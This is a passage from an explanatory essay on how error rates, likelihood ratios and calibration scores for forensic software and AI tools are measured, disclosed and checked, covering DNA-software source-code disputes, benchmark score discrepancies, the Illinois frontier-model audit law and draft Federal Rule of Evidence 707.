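This is a sensible way to use limited data, but it would need far more blind testing than laboratories do now. Morrison would also want separate results for different conditions, using a statistical model to estimate them where an examiner has taken too few tests. The ratio would then depend partly on the model, and a defence lawyer could reasonably ask how anyone has checked it.

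### Why not just give the error rate?

Error rates are easier to explain than likelihood ratios. A witness can tell a jury that examiners in a study made 3 false identifications in 693 comparisons of different guns, and everyone will understand. Aggadi and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether jurors can use likelihood ratios correctly. Using one correctly means multiplying the odds by the ratio, but people tend to add pieces of evidence together.

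Jurors may also hear "213" and conclude that the odds are 213 to 1 that the suspect's gun fired the shot. But they can make the same mistake with an error rate, hearing "0.4%" and concluding that the match is 99.6% certain. So the risk of misreading is a reason to explain either figure carefully, but only a weak reason to prefer the error rate.

A more serious objection is that some likelihood ratios leave out blunders. A DNA expert may report a ratio of a billion because only one person in a billion has the profile, ignoring the much greater chance of a laboratory mix-up. Biedermann gives a formula, from earlier work on DNA, that includes false positives:

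likelihood ratio ≈ 1 / (rarity + false positive probability × (1 − rarity))

If the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 comparisons of different profiles, the ratio falls from a billion to about 1,000. A rarer profile would hardly change that ratio.

Ratios based on examiners' answers include any blunders made during the study. But researchers usually label and post the samples themselves, so neither these ratios nor an error rate from the same study can show how often a police store or a laboratory mixes up real evidence.

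Biedermann also describes a way to reason about a source whose error rates nobody has measured, which could apply to a new AI tool. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 90% chance that the tool always reports the truth about some fact, and a 10% chance that its answers are random, with half of them positive. A positive answer then has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 if the fact is true and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if it is false, so it is 19 times as likely if the fact is true. Even a small doubt about whether a tool works at all therefore greatly limits the value of its answers as evidence.

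### The criticism from Lausanne

Biedermann, of the University of Lausanne, thinks courts misunderstand what error rates can do. One mistake, which he calls the "accuracy fallacy", is to assume that a report is probably right because its source usually reports a fact when that fact is true. In his example, an examiner reports matching features for 90% of the pairs of samples that have them and 5% of the pairs that don't. Because only about a tenth of the pairs have matching features, only 69% of the reported matches are real.

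Biedermann draws a stronger conclusion from the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of 100,000 cases. He argues that no amount of testing can measure how likely a particular report is to be right, because that depends partly on the other evidence in the case. He says the same is true of AI output.

Biedermann's second criticism, in *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, is that one figure can't fairly describe a whole profession, because it favours the poor examiner and penalises the good one. He also rejects the comparison with medical tests. A factory-made test kit works on much the same kind of blood sample in a clinic as it did in the trial, whereas marks from crime scenes vary widely, and "there are as many black boxes as there are human examiners". AI is somewhere in between, because every copy of a program is the same, as with a test kit, but users may give it almost anything.

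Biedermann's third objection also applies to likelihood ratios like those from Chapnick's data. They measure the value of the examiner's conclusion without accounting for differences between the marks. A clear fingerprint with twenty points of detail is much better evidence than a smear with eight, but if an examiner identifies both, the calculation gives them the same ratio. He therefore wants experts to report on the features themselves instead of choosing one of the three answers. Morrison, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *A strawman with machine learning for a brain*, agree "wholeheartedly" with his criticism of research that treats the task as identification, but reject what he says about machine learning.

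Biedermann's alternative would help with the fingerprint and the smear, but it wouldn't remove the reference-class problem. How rare a set of marks is depends on which guns or fingers the researchers compare it with. The expert may also misread the marks, and only tests with known answers can show how often that happens. Biedermann concedes that error rates are useful as a rough starting point, which a court can adjust for the examiner and the evidence in the case. Without error rates, a court couldn't tell whether one technique is generally better than another.

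### When an AI system states its confidence

Unlike a general error rate, an AI system's confidence score applies to a single answer. But the score is useful as a probability only if the system is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

Here are invented results for a legal research tool that answers questions about federal and state law.

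| Stated confidence | All answers right | Federal law | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 760 of 800 (95%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| 70% | 350 of 500 (70%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| 50% | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated overall, but when it gives 90% confidence for an answer about state law, the answer has only a 70% chance of being right. The tool is too cautious about federal law and too confident about state law, and the two errors cancel out in the total. The expected calibration error, a standard summary, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. It is zero for the whole table and 16 percentage points for state law.

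The vendor could correct the scores for state law, but some narrower groups, such as the tax law of one state, will always have too few graded answers to check. Calibrated scores can also be uninformative. A tool that gave 79% confidence to every answer in the table would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help the lawyer decide which answers to trust.

A confidence score also depends on the starting odds in the test used to calibrate it. Suppose a detector is 90% confident that an essay is machine-written, and its developers calibrated it on a test in which half the essays were machine-written. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and because the test's starting odds were even, the likelihood ratio is also 9. At a school where only 5% of essays are machine-written, the starting odds are 19 to 1 against, so the chance that this essay is machine-written is 9 / (9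 + 19), or about 32%. A teacher who relied on the 90% figure would accuse far too many students.

Language models can express confidence in two ways, which may give different results. One is the probability the model assigns internally to its answer. OpenAI reported in 2023 that on a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's internal probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.7 percentage points before the training that made it a chat assistant, and 7.4 points afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprinted the comparison in their 2025 paper on hallucination and argued that initial training tends to make a model calibrated and that later training can undo this.

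The other way is to ask the model how sure it is. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions released in January 2025, did this with several leading models. GPT-4o got about 3% of the questions right, and its calibration error was around 90 percentage points, so it was confident in nearly all of its wrong answers. But the exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer. A model well calibrated on ordinary questions would also have looked overconfident on these, much as the legal tool does on state law.

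Those models are out of date, and neither result shows how well calibrated a current product is. A buyer would need a calibration table for the current version, based on the score users see and on questions like her own.

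## What must be disclosed so that outsiders can check the figure?

A buyer who wants a calibration table usually has to get it from the vendor, who also decides how much of the testing to reveal. Criminal defendants faced this problem before lawyers began using chatbots, when prosecutors started relying on software that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, considered a dispute over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. Police had arrested Pickett within a few blocks of a fatal shooting in Jersey City in April 2017 and found a revolver along his route. The DNA on the revolver was too poor for traditional analysis, so the prosecution sent the laboratory's data to Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele. The program linked the DNA to Pickett. His lawyers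 asked for its source code, but Cybergenetics would show it only under strict conditions.

### What the software calculates

A person inherits two variants, one from each parent, at each place on the genome that a laboratory tests. One person's DNA therefore produces at most two true peaks on the chart at each place, while a mixture from three people can produce up to six. If there is very little DNA, true peaks can go missing and false ones can appear.

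TrueAllele and its competitor STRmix try many combinations of DNA profiles and calculate how well each would explain the peaks. They then report a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the peaks are if the suspect contributed with how probable they are if an unrelated person did instead.

Different methods can give very different likelihood ratios for the same DNA mixture. The STRmix team (2021) quotes an example in which TrueAllele gave 189 billion and an older method gave 13,000, mainly because the older method ignored peak heights. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a NIST review by Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), concludes that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio.

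Testers can still measure errors. They can mix DNA from people they know and count how often the program supports including someone who wasn't in the mixture. They can also check whether the ratios run too high. For every possible result, the ratio multiplied by the result's probability for a non-contributor equals its probability for a contributor. Adding up over all results gives

average ratio for non-contributors = sum of P(result | contributor) = 1

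If the model is right, at most one non-contributor in 1,000 should have a ratio of 1,000 or more, on average. If 500 out of 100,000 do, the program is overstating the evidence. An outsider needs the result of every comparison to do this check, so a summary saying that the program "performed well" is not enough.

### What Pickett's lawyers asked for

Cybergenetics and police laboratories had conducted 36 validation studies of TrueAllele since 2009, and seven of them had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics and the prosecution's expert witness, was an author of six of the seven and had advised on the seventh. Upturn, an advocacy group, told the court that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

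The defence wanted the code and the records of its development. Perlin replied that at least ten other groups had similar software and that competitors could profit from the code. He added that the method was already public, that anyone could test the program online without buying it, and that reading its 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The company offered an inspection under video surveillance, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic fine of $1,000,000 for a breach. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that he would not be able to run the code.

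The Appellate Division ruled for Pickett in February 2021. It held that defendants who show a particular need may see the code, test records, bug reports and change logs of such novel software, under a protective order that keeps them confidential. Eighteen courts had refused similar requests about TrueAllele. The Appellate Division found that those courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and studies, and that later courts had relied on earlier ones, creating a "house of cards".

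The prosecutor asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the opinion "relied on incorrect information", according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). Other courts have continued to disagree. Aubrey Butler (2025), in *Fingerprints of Injustice*, cites a New York ruling that TrueAllele's code did not have to be disclosed because scientists in the field already accepted the program.

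The commercial argument for keeping code secret is weak here. A protective order can keep the code from competitors, and STRmix's developers already offer their code to defence teams under a confidentiality agreement. Perlin makes a better argument, that testing matters more than code.

### Does reading the code find the errors?

New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool in thousands of prosecutions. Reviewers of its code found a function that dropped a tested DNA location from the calculation, without notifying users, whenever certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. The function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. It may have been added after a validation study, in which case the study tested a different calculation from the one used in court.

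The court's other example is much weaker. It said that analysts discovered errors in STRmix after its developers had to reveal the code. The STRmix team replied that code review had found none of the 14 coding errors discovered since release. Outsiders had inspected the code three times and missed errors. Users and developers noticed three errors because of odd results, and found the other eleven by recalculating intermediate steps. Later in the same opinion, the court acknowledged that testing had found STRmix's errors first.

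One outsider, Steven Myers, found three of them by redoing the program's calculations for individual samples in Excel. His work came up in a New Jersey Superior Court hearing in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025). The judge admitted results from STRmix versions 2.5.11 and 2.8.0. The defence's computer scientists had called a comprehensive review essential, but the judge noted that none of them had completed one for the hearing.

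To measure errors, outsiders mostly need a model's outputs and permission to test it. Reading its code can explain a fault or reveal one that affects only rare cases, but it doesn't produce an error rate. Code would help even less with a large language model, whose behaviour depends mainly on billions of learned numbers.

In *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should share a model's formula, test data and training data with independent researchers, though not necessarily with the public. They are writing about predictive systems rather than language models. Access to the training data would let researchers check whether test cases had leaked into it. But they go too far when they say that "black box AI is not susceptible to any statistical validation", because a black-box study provides such validation.

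### Why NIST declined a private look

Butler and colleagues at NIST set out to assess the reliability of DNA-mixture methods from public data. They concluded that the available validation data lacked details an outsider would need, such as the protocols and conditions of each test. Several laboratories replied that accreditation inspectors had already reviewed their studies, and invited NIST to review them privately. NIST declined, because a private review would only replace "trust the laboratory" with "trust the NIST authors who have looked at the laboratory data".

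After NIST published its draft in 2021, ESR, the New Zealand institute that helped develop STRmix, released summary data for each profile in several published studies (ESR 2021). This was a real improvement, but in its final version three years later, NIST still found public data inadequate and asked the profession to agree on minimum requirements and standard formats.

NIST was right that a private review wouldn't let anyone else check the conclusion, but it could still have caught miscounted results or missing cases. A private review is a reasonable second choice when data such as patients' records must stay private.

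### Four ways to check an error rate

Outsiders can check a published rate in several ways, and each needs different material.

| Check | What outsiders need | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the rate | Counts of every outcome, including excluded cases, and the formula | Arithmetic mistakes, dropped cases, a flattering denominator |
| Rescore stored outputs | Test items, outputs, answer key and scoring rules | Lenient or faulty grading |
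| Rerun the same version on the same items | The items, access to that version, its settings and the original logs | Hand-picked runs, a changed product, unreported help |
| Test new items | Access, and someone else to choose the items and establish the answers | Memorised answers, unusually easy cases |

Suppose a vendor advertises a 2% error rate, based on 20 errors in 1,000 items. The full counts show that the vendor tested 1,060 items and excluded 60 as "technical failures", including 18 wrong answers. Including those 60 items raises the rate to 38 / 1,060, or 3.6%. Outsiders rescore the outputs and find 12 more wrong answers that the vendor's grader had accepted, which raises the rate to 4.7%. They rerun the same version several times and get an average of 58 errors, or 5.5%, because the vendor had published its best run. Finally, they collect 1,000 new items from customers' work, and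 the product gets 80 wrong, or 8%.

The new items give the best estimate for customers, but if outsiders tested only on those, the vendor could dismiss the gap between 2% and 8% by saying the new items were harder. The other checks show that more than half of the gap came from how the vendor counted, graded and chose its runs.

Outsiders can rescore a sample instead of every output. If they check a random 300 of the outputs that the vendor marked correct and find no mistakes, the 3/n rule gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 1% on the error rate among outputs marked correct.

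Outsiders who rerun a test may not get the same result, even with the same data. The DNA analysis program STRmix starts its calculation at random points, so two runs on the same sample can differ unless the log records the random numbers from the first run and the second reuses them. If a language model runs on the vendor's computers, outsiders may be unable to reproduce a run exactly and have to compare averages over several runs. They also need the exact version identifier, and the vendor has to keep that version available.

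In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test that Epoch AI runs. Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, different surrounding software or a different set of problems. Without OpenAI's logs and outputs, outsiders could not determine how much each difference had contributed to the gap.

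### Can test items be both public and secret?

Outsiders need the test items to rescore a model's answers, but once a developer publishes the items, the next model may train on them. Keeping them secret protects the test from memorisation but also hides any mistakes in the answer key. OpenAI's auditors could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified only because they could read the tests.

One solution is to split the items at random, publish half and hold back the rest. Outsiders can inspect the public half for bad questions and wrong answers. Because the split is random, both halves should be about equally hard, so a much lower error rate on the public half suggests memorisation. If a model gets 4% of 1,000 public items wrong and 7% of 1,000 held-back items, the gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 5.

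The held-back items can leak too. Testing a model on the vendor's computers means sending the vendor the questions, and its engineers may be able to work out the answers. A contract can forbid the vendor to keep the questions, but the tester can't easily verify that the vendor has complied. Using each item only once is safer but expensive. Publishing items after their last use lets anyone check old results without compromising the current test.

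A trusted third party can also run the vendor's software on secret test items, so that neither side gets the other's material. Butler similarly proposes a federal agency whose advisers would examine proprietary software in confidence and explain it to judges. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) proposes test harnesses, software that legal institutions could use to evaluate AI tools on their own private data. A law firm could then publish error counts for each kind of document without releasing a client's papers.

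NIST's objection applies to all of these arrangements, since the public has to trust whoever saw the items. The third party can reduce the problem by publishing the result for each item, labelled by type and difficulty. Before the test, it can also publish a hash of the items, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file changes. When the third party later releases the items, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody swapped difficult items for easy ones.

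### Why register a test plan?

A hash proves that the items stayed the same, but a vendor can still choose which test to report. By the 3/n rule, a product whose true error rate is 1% has about a 5% chance of making no errors in a test of 300 items. If the vendor runs ten such tests, the chance that at least one comes out clean is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 40%

A vendor that ran ten tests could publish only the one with no errors and claim an error rate "below 1% with 95% confidence". The calculation would be correct if the vendor had run only that test, but it would be badly misleading with the other nine left out.

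Registration means depositing a dated test plan with someone else before anyone knows the results. In the plan, the testers should specify which version they will test, how they will choose the items, how many they will use, which cases they may exclude, how they will grade the answers, how many runs they will do and which error rate they will report. They should also specify when they will stop testing, because otherwise the vendor could keep adding items until the rate looks good.

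Registering an analysis plan before testing would have helped with the first Ames study, whose false positive rate depends on how one treats inconclusives. A registered plan can show that nobody chose the treatment after seeing the results, though not which treatment is best. The registry must also list tests whose results never appeared, so that readers know to ask about the other nine if a vendor registers ten tests and publishes one.

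Testers sometimes have to change their plans, for example because an answer key contains a mistake. They can correct the key and report the error rate under both the old and new versions.

### Who counts as independent?

In the *Caneiro* hearing, John Buckleton, a co-developer of STRmix, described three kinds of independence in a voluntary engineering standard. Technical independence means that people other than the programmers check the software. Managerial independence means that the checkers and programmers report to different managers. Financial independence means that an organisation outside the developer controls the testing budget.

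Buckleton said that STRmix had financial independence because its coders were civil servants on government salaries. Government salaries protect individuals from some pressure, but they don't provide the independence the standard requires. ESR, his employer, does all the testing. Its partner, a South Australian laboratory, receives 10% of licence sales, or about $1 million a year, so total sales are around $10 million a year. The organisations behind STRmix therefore have a financial interest in good results. Police laboratories are better placed to test it, but they also want a tool they have bought to hold up in court.

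Readers need to know when a developer has funded a test so that they can allow for its interest in the result, even though the funding doesn't make the result wrong. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, though Epoch AI held some back. More troublingly, an agreement prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced o3's score.

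A tester should get a fee that doesn't depend on the result, choose the cases herself, and be free to publish her findings. The right to publish is probably the most important of these. If ten honest testers each need the vendor's permission to publish, the vendor can release only the most favourable report. Under the Texas settlement, Pieces could provide an auditor's certificate without the counts, but outsiders couldn't use it to carry out any of the four checks.

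Most outside testing of AI models is voluntary. Companies such as Artificial Analysis test released models through ordinary access. This lets them choose their own questions and publish without permission, but they see only the answers. Government institutes and research groups test some models before release, usually by agreement with the developer. They may get deeper access, but the agreement can limit what they publish.

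Buyers in specialised fields often have even less information. Williams reports that New York's state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks of legal AI are unavailable, while legal aid programmes are advised to track their own error rates. A small legal aid office would struggle to do that, because checking 300 answers at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, and the vendor might update the tool before the office finished.

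### What will Illinois audit?

From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year. The Act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the otherwise similar laws in California and New York don't require such an audit.

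The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on catastrophic risk, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The developer must write and follow a framework for managing these risks, publish summaries of its assessments, and say how far outside evaluators took part. The audit provisions don't require anyone to measure error rates in general, such as how often a model misstates the law or invents a symptom.

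An audit could still involve an error rate indirectly. For example, a developer's framework might require its safeguards to block 99.9% of requests for help with a biological weapon. The auditor would then have reason to check whether the developer tested the safeguards and acted on the result. But the Act doesn't set a sample size or confidence level for such a test, or require the auditor to repeat it.

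The rules on independence are fairly good. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. However, the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient.

Access is a bigger weakness. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. Pickett's expert objected to much the same conditions. An auditor could recalculate a rate under these conditions but would struggle to rescore thousands of outputs or consult a specialist about the doubtful ones.

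Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer decides what to redact, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It could therefore remove the counts behind an error rate, leaving readers unable to check the auditor's conclusion.

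## How do courts and regulators use error rates for AI?

An Illinois developer will be able to black out the counts behind an error rate. That will be harder for a party who relies on an expert in a US federal court, because the opponent will ask for the counts and a judge must rule on whether the method is reliable. The judge applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which turned *Daubert* into a written rule. Since December 2023, it has required the party offering the expert to show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

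These requirements are older than the 2023 wording, but many courts had treated them as questions of weight, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). (Jesse Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules.) Treating a flaw as a question of weight means admitting the testimony and letting the jury decide how much the flaw matters. A judge could therefore let a jury hear about a match without first deciding whether anyone had measured how often such matches are wrong.

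"More likely than not" means that the judge has to be more than 50% sure that a method is reliable, not that a method passes if 51% of its answers are right. The rule doesn't define how accurate a reliable method must be.

The standard of proof also affects which error rate a party can claim. Suppose a program makes no errors in 100 independent tests, so the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3%. If every possible rate seemed equally plausible before the tests, the true rate is now more likely than not to be below 0.7%. A lawyer could truthfully tell the judge that the evidence for a rate below 0.7% meets the "more likely than not" standard. But there is an almost even chance that the true rate is higher, so the judge also needs to see the 3% limit.

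In its explanatory note to the 2023 amendment, the committee gives special attention to forensic evidence. It advises judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, based where appropriate on studies of how often the method gives accurate results. It doesn't specify an acceptable rate. It also warns experts who use subjective methods not to claim absolute certainty.

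### Different rulings on similar evidence

In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland applied its version of the *Daubert* test to firearms testimony in a murder case. An examiner had told the jury, without qualification, that bullets from the crime came from a particular revolver. The court ruled 4–3 that the trial judge should not have allowed this testimony, and it ordered a new trial. The court said an examiner could testify that the marks were consistent or inconsistent with those from a known gun, but the studies did not justify naming that gun as the source.

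The majority considered the studies' low false positive rates the best argument for the testimony, but it doubted, with good reason, that those rates applied to casework. It cited the many inconclusive answers, the differences between studies and casework, and how often examiners in the second Ames study disagreed with each other and with their own earlier answers.

The court's remedy is less convincing, because "consistent with" could describe marks that half of all guns leave or marks that one gun in 10,000 leaves. A juror who hears only that phrase has to guess how common the marks are. The jury would learn more from the full table of answers in the studies, including the inconclusive ones.

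Other courts have accepted the same kind of testimony. In *United States v. Brown* (2020), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a trial judge's decision to admit it and called the method's error rate low because it was in the single digits. But the strength of an identification varies widely within that range. If examiners identify 90% of true matches, an identification has a likelihood ratio of 90 when the false positive rate is 1%, but only 10 when it is 9%.

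Courts have usually accepted DNA software too. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), STRmix had produced a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favour of the defendant's DNA being on a gun. The trial judge excluded the result, but the appeals court reversed that decision, partly because of a study that compared DNA mixtures with about 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of those people.

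The remaining 0.9% includes everyone whose ratio even slightly favoured inclusion. The jury needed to know how often a non-contributor gets a ratio near 49 million. That is presumably far rarer, so the 0.9% overstates the risk of a false match this strong. But the study was too small to confirm that the 49 million is right. Even if none of the 300,000 people came close to it, the 3/n rule would show only that fewer than about 1 in 100,000 non-contributors do.

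### Why is there no maximum error rate?

Neither the Supreme Court nor the rules committee has set an error-rate requirement for expert testimony, partly because Rule 702 also covers land valuers, historians and fire investigators, whose errors may never have been counted.

Courts also deliberately admit weak evidence because it can be useful in combination with other evidence. A positive result could help a jury that already has good reason to suspect someone, even if the same result would be nearly worthless when it came from a database search and nothing else pointed to the suspect.

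A maximum error rate would also be easy to get around. The examiners in the first Ames study had a false positive rate of 1.0%, 1.5% or 35%, depending on how inconclusives are treated, so a court's choice of method would decide whether they met a 5% limit. If the court ignored inconclusives, a laboratory or software vendor could meet almost any limit by calling the hardest cases inconclusive.

So the lack of a threshold is defensible. Letting a judge call an error rate "low" without specifying which rate she means is harder to defend, and probably explains some of the conflict between rulings.

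The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies publish, is a teaching aid for judges. The fourth edition came out at the end of 2025 with a new chapter on AI. The manual may help a judge ask better questions about an error rate, but it has no legal force, so it can't require a party to answer them.

### What if no expert testifies?

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, but an AI result can reach a jury without one. A police officer might run a face through a matching program and report the name it gives without knowing how it works. A party can also submit a computer's output with a certificate that it is authentic, which doesn't establish that the output is correct. Furman explains that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply in either situation. It does apply when an expert uses AI to reach her own conclusion.

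In August 2025 the committee published a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. It covered "machine-generated evidence" that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it as testimony. A court could admit such evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)" (quoted in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

The committee held two public hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three comments supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers (ACTL) endorsed it because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) urged the committee to reject it, arguing that "machine-generated" covered technologies unrelated to AI and that the draft would probably encourage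 parties to offer unreliable evidence.

That last worry was common. Someone who read the draft as instructions could conclude that an expert was optional. Critics also found the exemption for simple instruments vague, and some wanted standards for AI that were separate from Rule 702. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter, advised against separate standards because the same AI result would then have to meet different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

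The most basic objection to Rule 707 was that it addressed a problem that didn't exist. In testimony that U.S. Courts (2026) published for a January hearing, one witness quoted an earlier assessment that the committee's examples were unlikely ever to occur. The Justice Department agreed that the problem had yet to appear in court and told the committee it would rather have no such rule, because judges can already insist on an expert.

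Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Police use a tool called Cellebrite to copy the contents of phones, and Owens said that a plain copy may need no expert. But if investigators feed the contents to an AI tool that infers who is working with whom, she said, the tool is doing an analyst's job. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the committee, added that a judge can currently admit such an inference through an ordinary witness without scrutiny under Rule 702.

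There are few reported cases, but this is weak evidence that the problem is rare. If no rule clearly bars the evidence, a defence lawyer has less reason to object, and without an objection the judge has nothing to write an opinion about. A survey of defence lawyers would show more about how common the problem is than a search of published rulings.

### The redraft of May 2026

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee considered three versions of a revised rule. One would always require an expert to establish that the AI was reliable before the judge admitted its output. Another would also require an expert at trial, so that the other side could cross-examine them. The members preferred a compromise under which the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert, but the judge may rely on other proof "in exceptional circumstances".

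The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", using a definition from a 2020 federal statute, and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It also requires reasonable notice to the other side and exempts facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a driving distance from Google Maps. The Justice Department still objected that many common tools mix AI with other technology and that judges would disagree about which facts needed no proof.

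A draft explanatory note suggests that a judge first consider the inputs, particularly whether the training data represent the population in the case. This is a reasonable question, but it is an indirect way to learn about errors. A face-matching program trained mostly on photographs of young adults may or may not do badly on pensioners. Testing it on pensioners would show whether it does.

Under the note, the judge should also consider whether anyone has validated the process "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". This factor matters most for an error rate. Suppose testers give a face-matching program 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people, and it wrongly matches 20 of them, or 0.2%. In 200 of the pairs, one photograph is a dim picture from a security camera, and those pairs account for 16 of the errors. The program's false positive rate is therefore 8% on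 pairs with a dim picture and 0.04% on the rest. If the police identified the defendant from a dim picture, an expert who quoted 0.2% would understate the rate by a factor of 40.

The judge should also look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output. With a language model, the other side could run the same request many times and count how often each answer appears. If the model names the defendant in 14 of 20 runs, the jury should also hear about the six that did not. The note would allow something like this, since it suggests that an opponent might challenge an AI result by showing earlier inconsistencies, as with a human witness.

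The note also recommends considering whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can get access to it, for example through research licences. It further recommends considering whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. Lawyers can disagree widely about how much information is enough, as they did in the New Jersey dispute over TrueAllele's source code.

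These are better questions than many courts have asked about firearms examiners. However, the note repeatedly refers to a "low rate of error" without saying how low or at what level of confidence. It also doesn't mention abstentions, so a program that declined 90% of the test cases and got the rest right could satisfy the note's wording, and the judge might never learn about the cases it declined.

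### Can a low error rate make up for the lack of an explanation?

Often nobody can explain how an AI system reached a particular result. The draft note says that the judge should then usually find that the method hasn't been shown to be reliable. But it allows the party offering the result to overcome this with both an expert's description of how developers trained the system and proof, such as validation studies, that its error rate is low.

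There is a good argument for this allowance. People can't fully explain how they recognise a face, and for much the same reason PCAST accepted black-box studies as the way to test fingerprint examiners. An explanation can also be persuasive and wrong. A firearms examiner can point to every matching scratch on two bullets, but that doesn't show how often such scratches mislead her. An error count shows better than an explanation does whether a method works for cases like those in the test.

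The argument weakens when the case differs from the test. In the example of the dim photographs, testers could calculate the 8% only because they had recorded the lighting. If they hadn't, the study would have reported 0.2%, and the judge could not have discovered the problem from the data. Someone who understood which facial features the program used might have predicted it. Explanations are therefore most useful for deciding which conditions to test and for spotting cases that fall outside them.

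A low error rate should offset the lack of an explanation only if the study covered the conditions that matter in the case, with enough examples of each to give a useful upper limit. Even if the program had made no errors on the 200 dim pairs, the upper limit on its error rate for dim pictures would be about 1.5%. The question about similar circumstances, which the draft note already includes as one consideration among several, should be a condition of the allowance.

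The note doesn't mention that the expert's account of the training can also help the other side find out whether the test cases were in the training data. If they were, the low error rate would be worthless.

The draft is less persuasive when it allows studies to replace the expert. Its example of proof that might be enough is "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error." Somebody still has to explain the studies to the judge, who may not notice, for instance, that a reported 2,000 answers came from only 200 questions. Roth pointed out that the draft uses the word "providing" an expert, which may require only a written statement, but even a written statement would give the opponent something to challenge.

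Lawyers for Civil Justice asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether a party can properly test admitted AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. The draft note acknowledges this concern and proposes that judges consider warning jurors that machine output can be wrong. Jurors would learn little from this warning, because even those who assume errors are extremely rare accept that they are possible. Measured error rates would be more useful to them.

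### What happened in the autumn?

The committee decided in May to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers before going further. It met in Boston on 15 October 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are convincing fabrications made with AI. Staff from OpenAI and Meta told the committee that people can't tell recent fakes from real recordings. OpenAI's Shira Anderson said she didn't expect any scientific method to detect AI images in the future.

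Deepfakes fall under a separate draft, Rule 901(c). Anyone who claims that a recording is fake would first have to offer some evidence of fabrication, and the party relying on the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely real than not. Both drafts could apply to the same recording, because a deepfake detector's score is itself an AI result. A lawyer who supports a claim of fakery with such a score and no expert may need an error rate for the detector.

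Rule 707 is still a draft, so judges must use the existing rules for now. The committee had agreed that the redraft would need a new round of public comment, and PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) does not list the redraft among the proposed evidence amendments. The parent committee, which must approve publication, next meets on 5 January 2027. In May, Furman said that a rule published that summer would take effect no earlier than December 2028. On the same timetable, a Rule 707 published in summer 2027 would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

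### Treating AI output as hearsay

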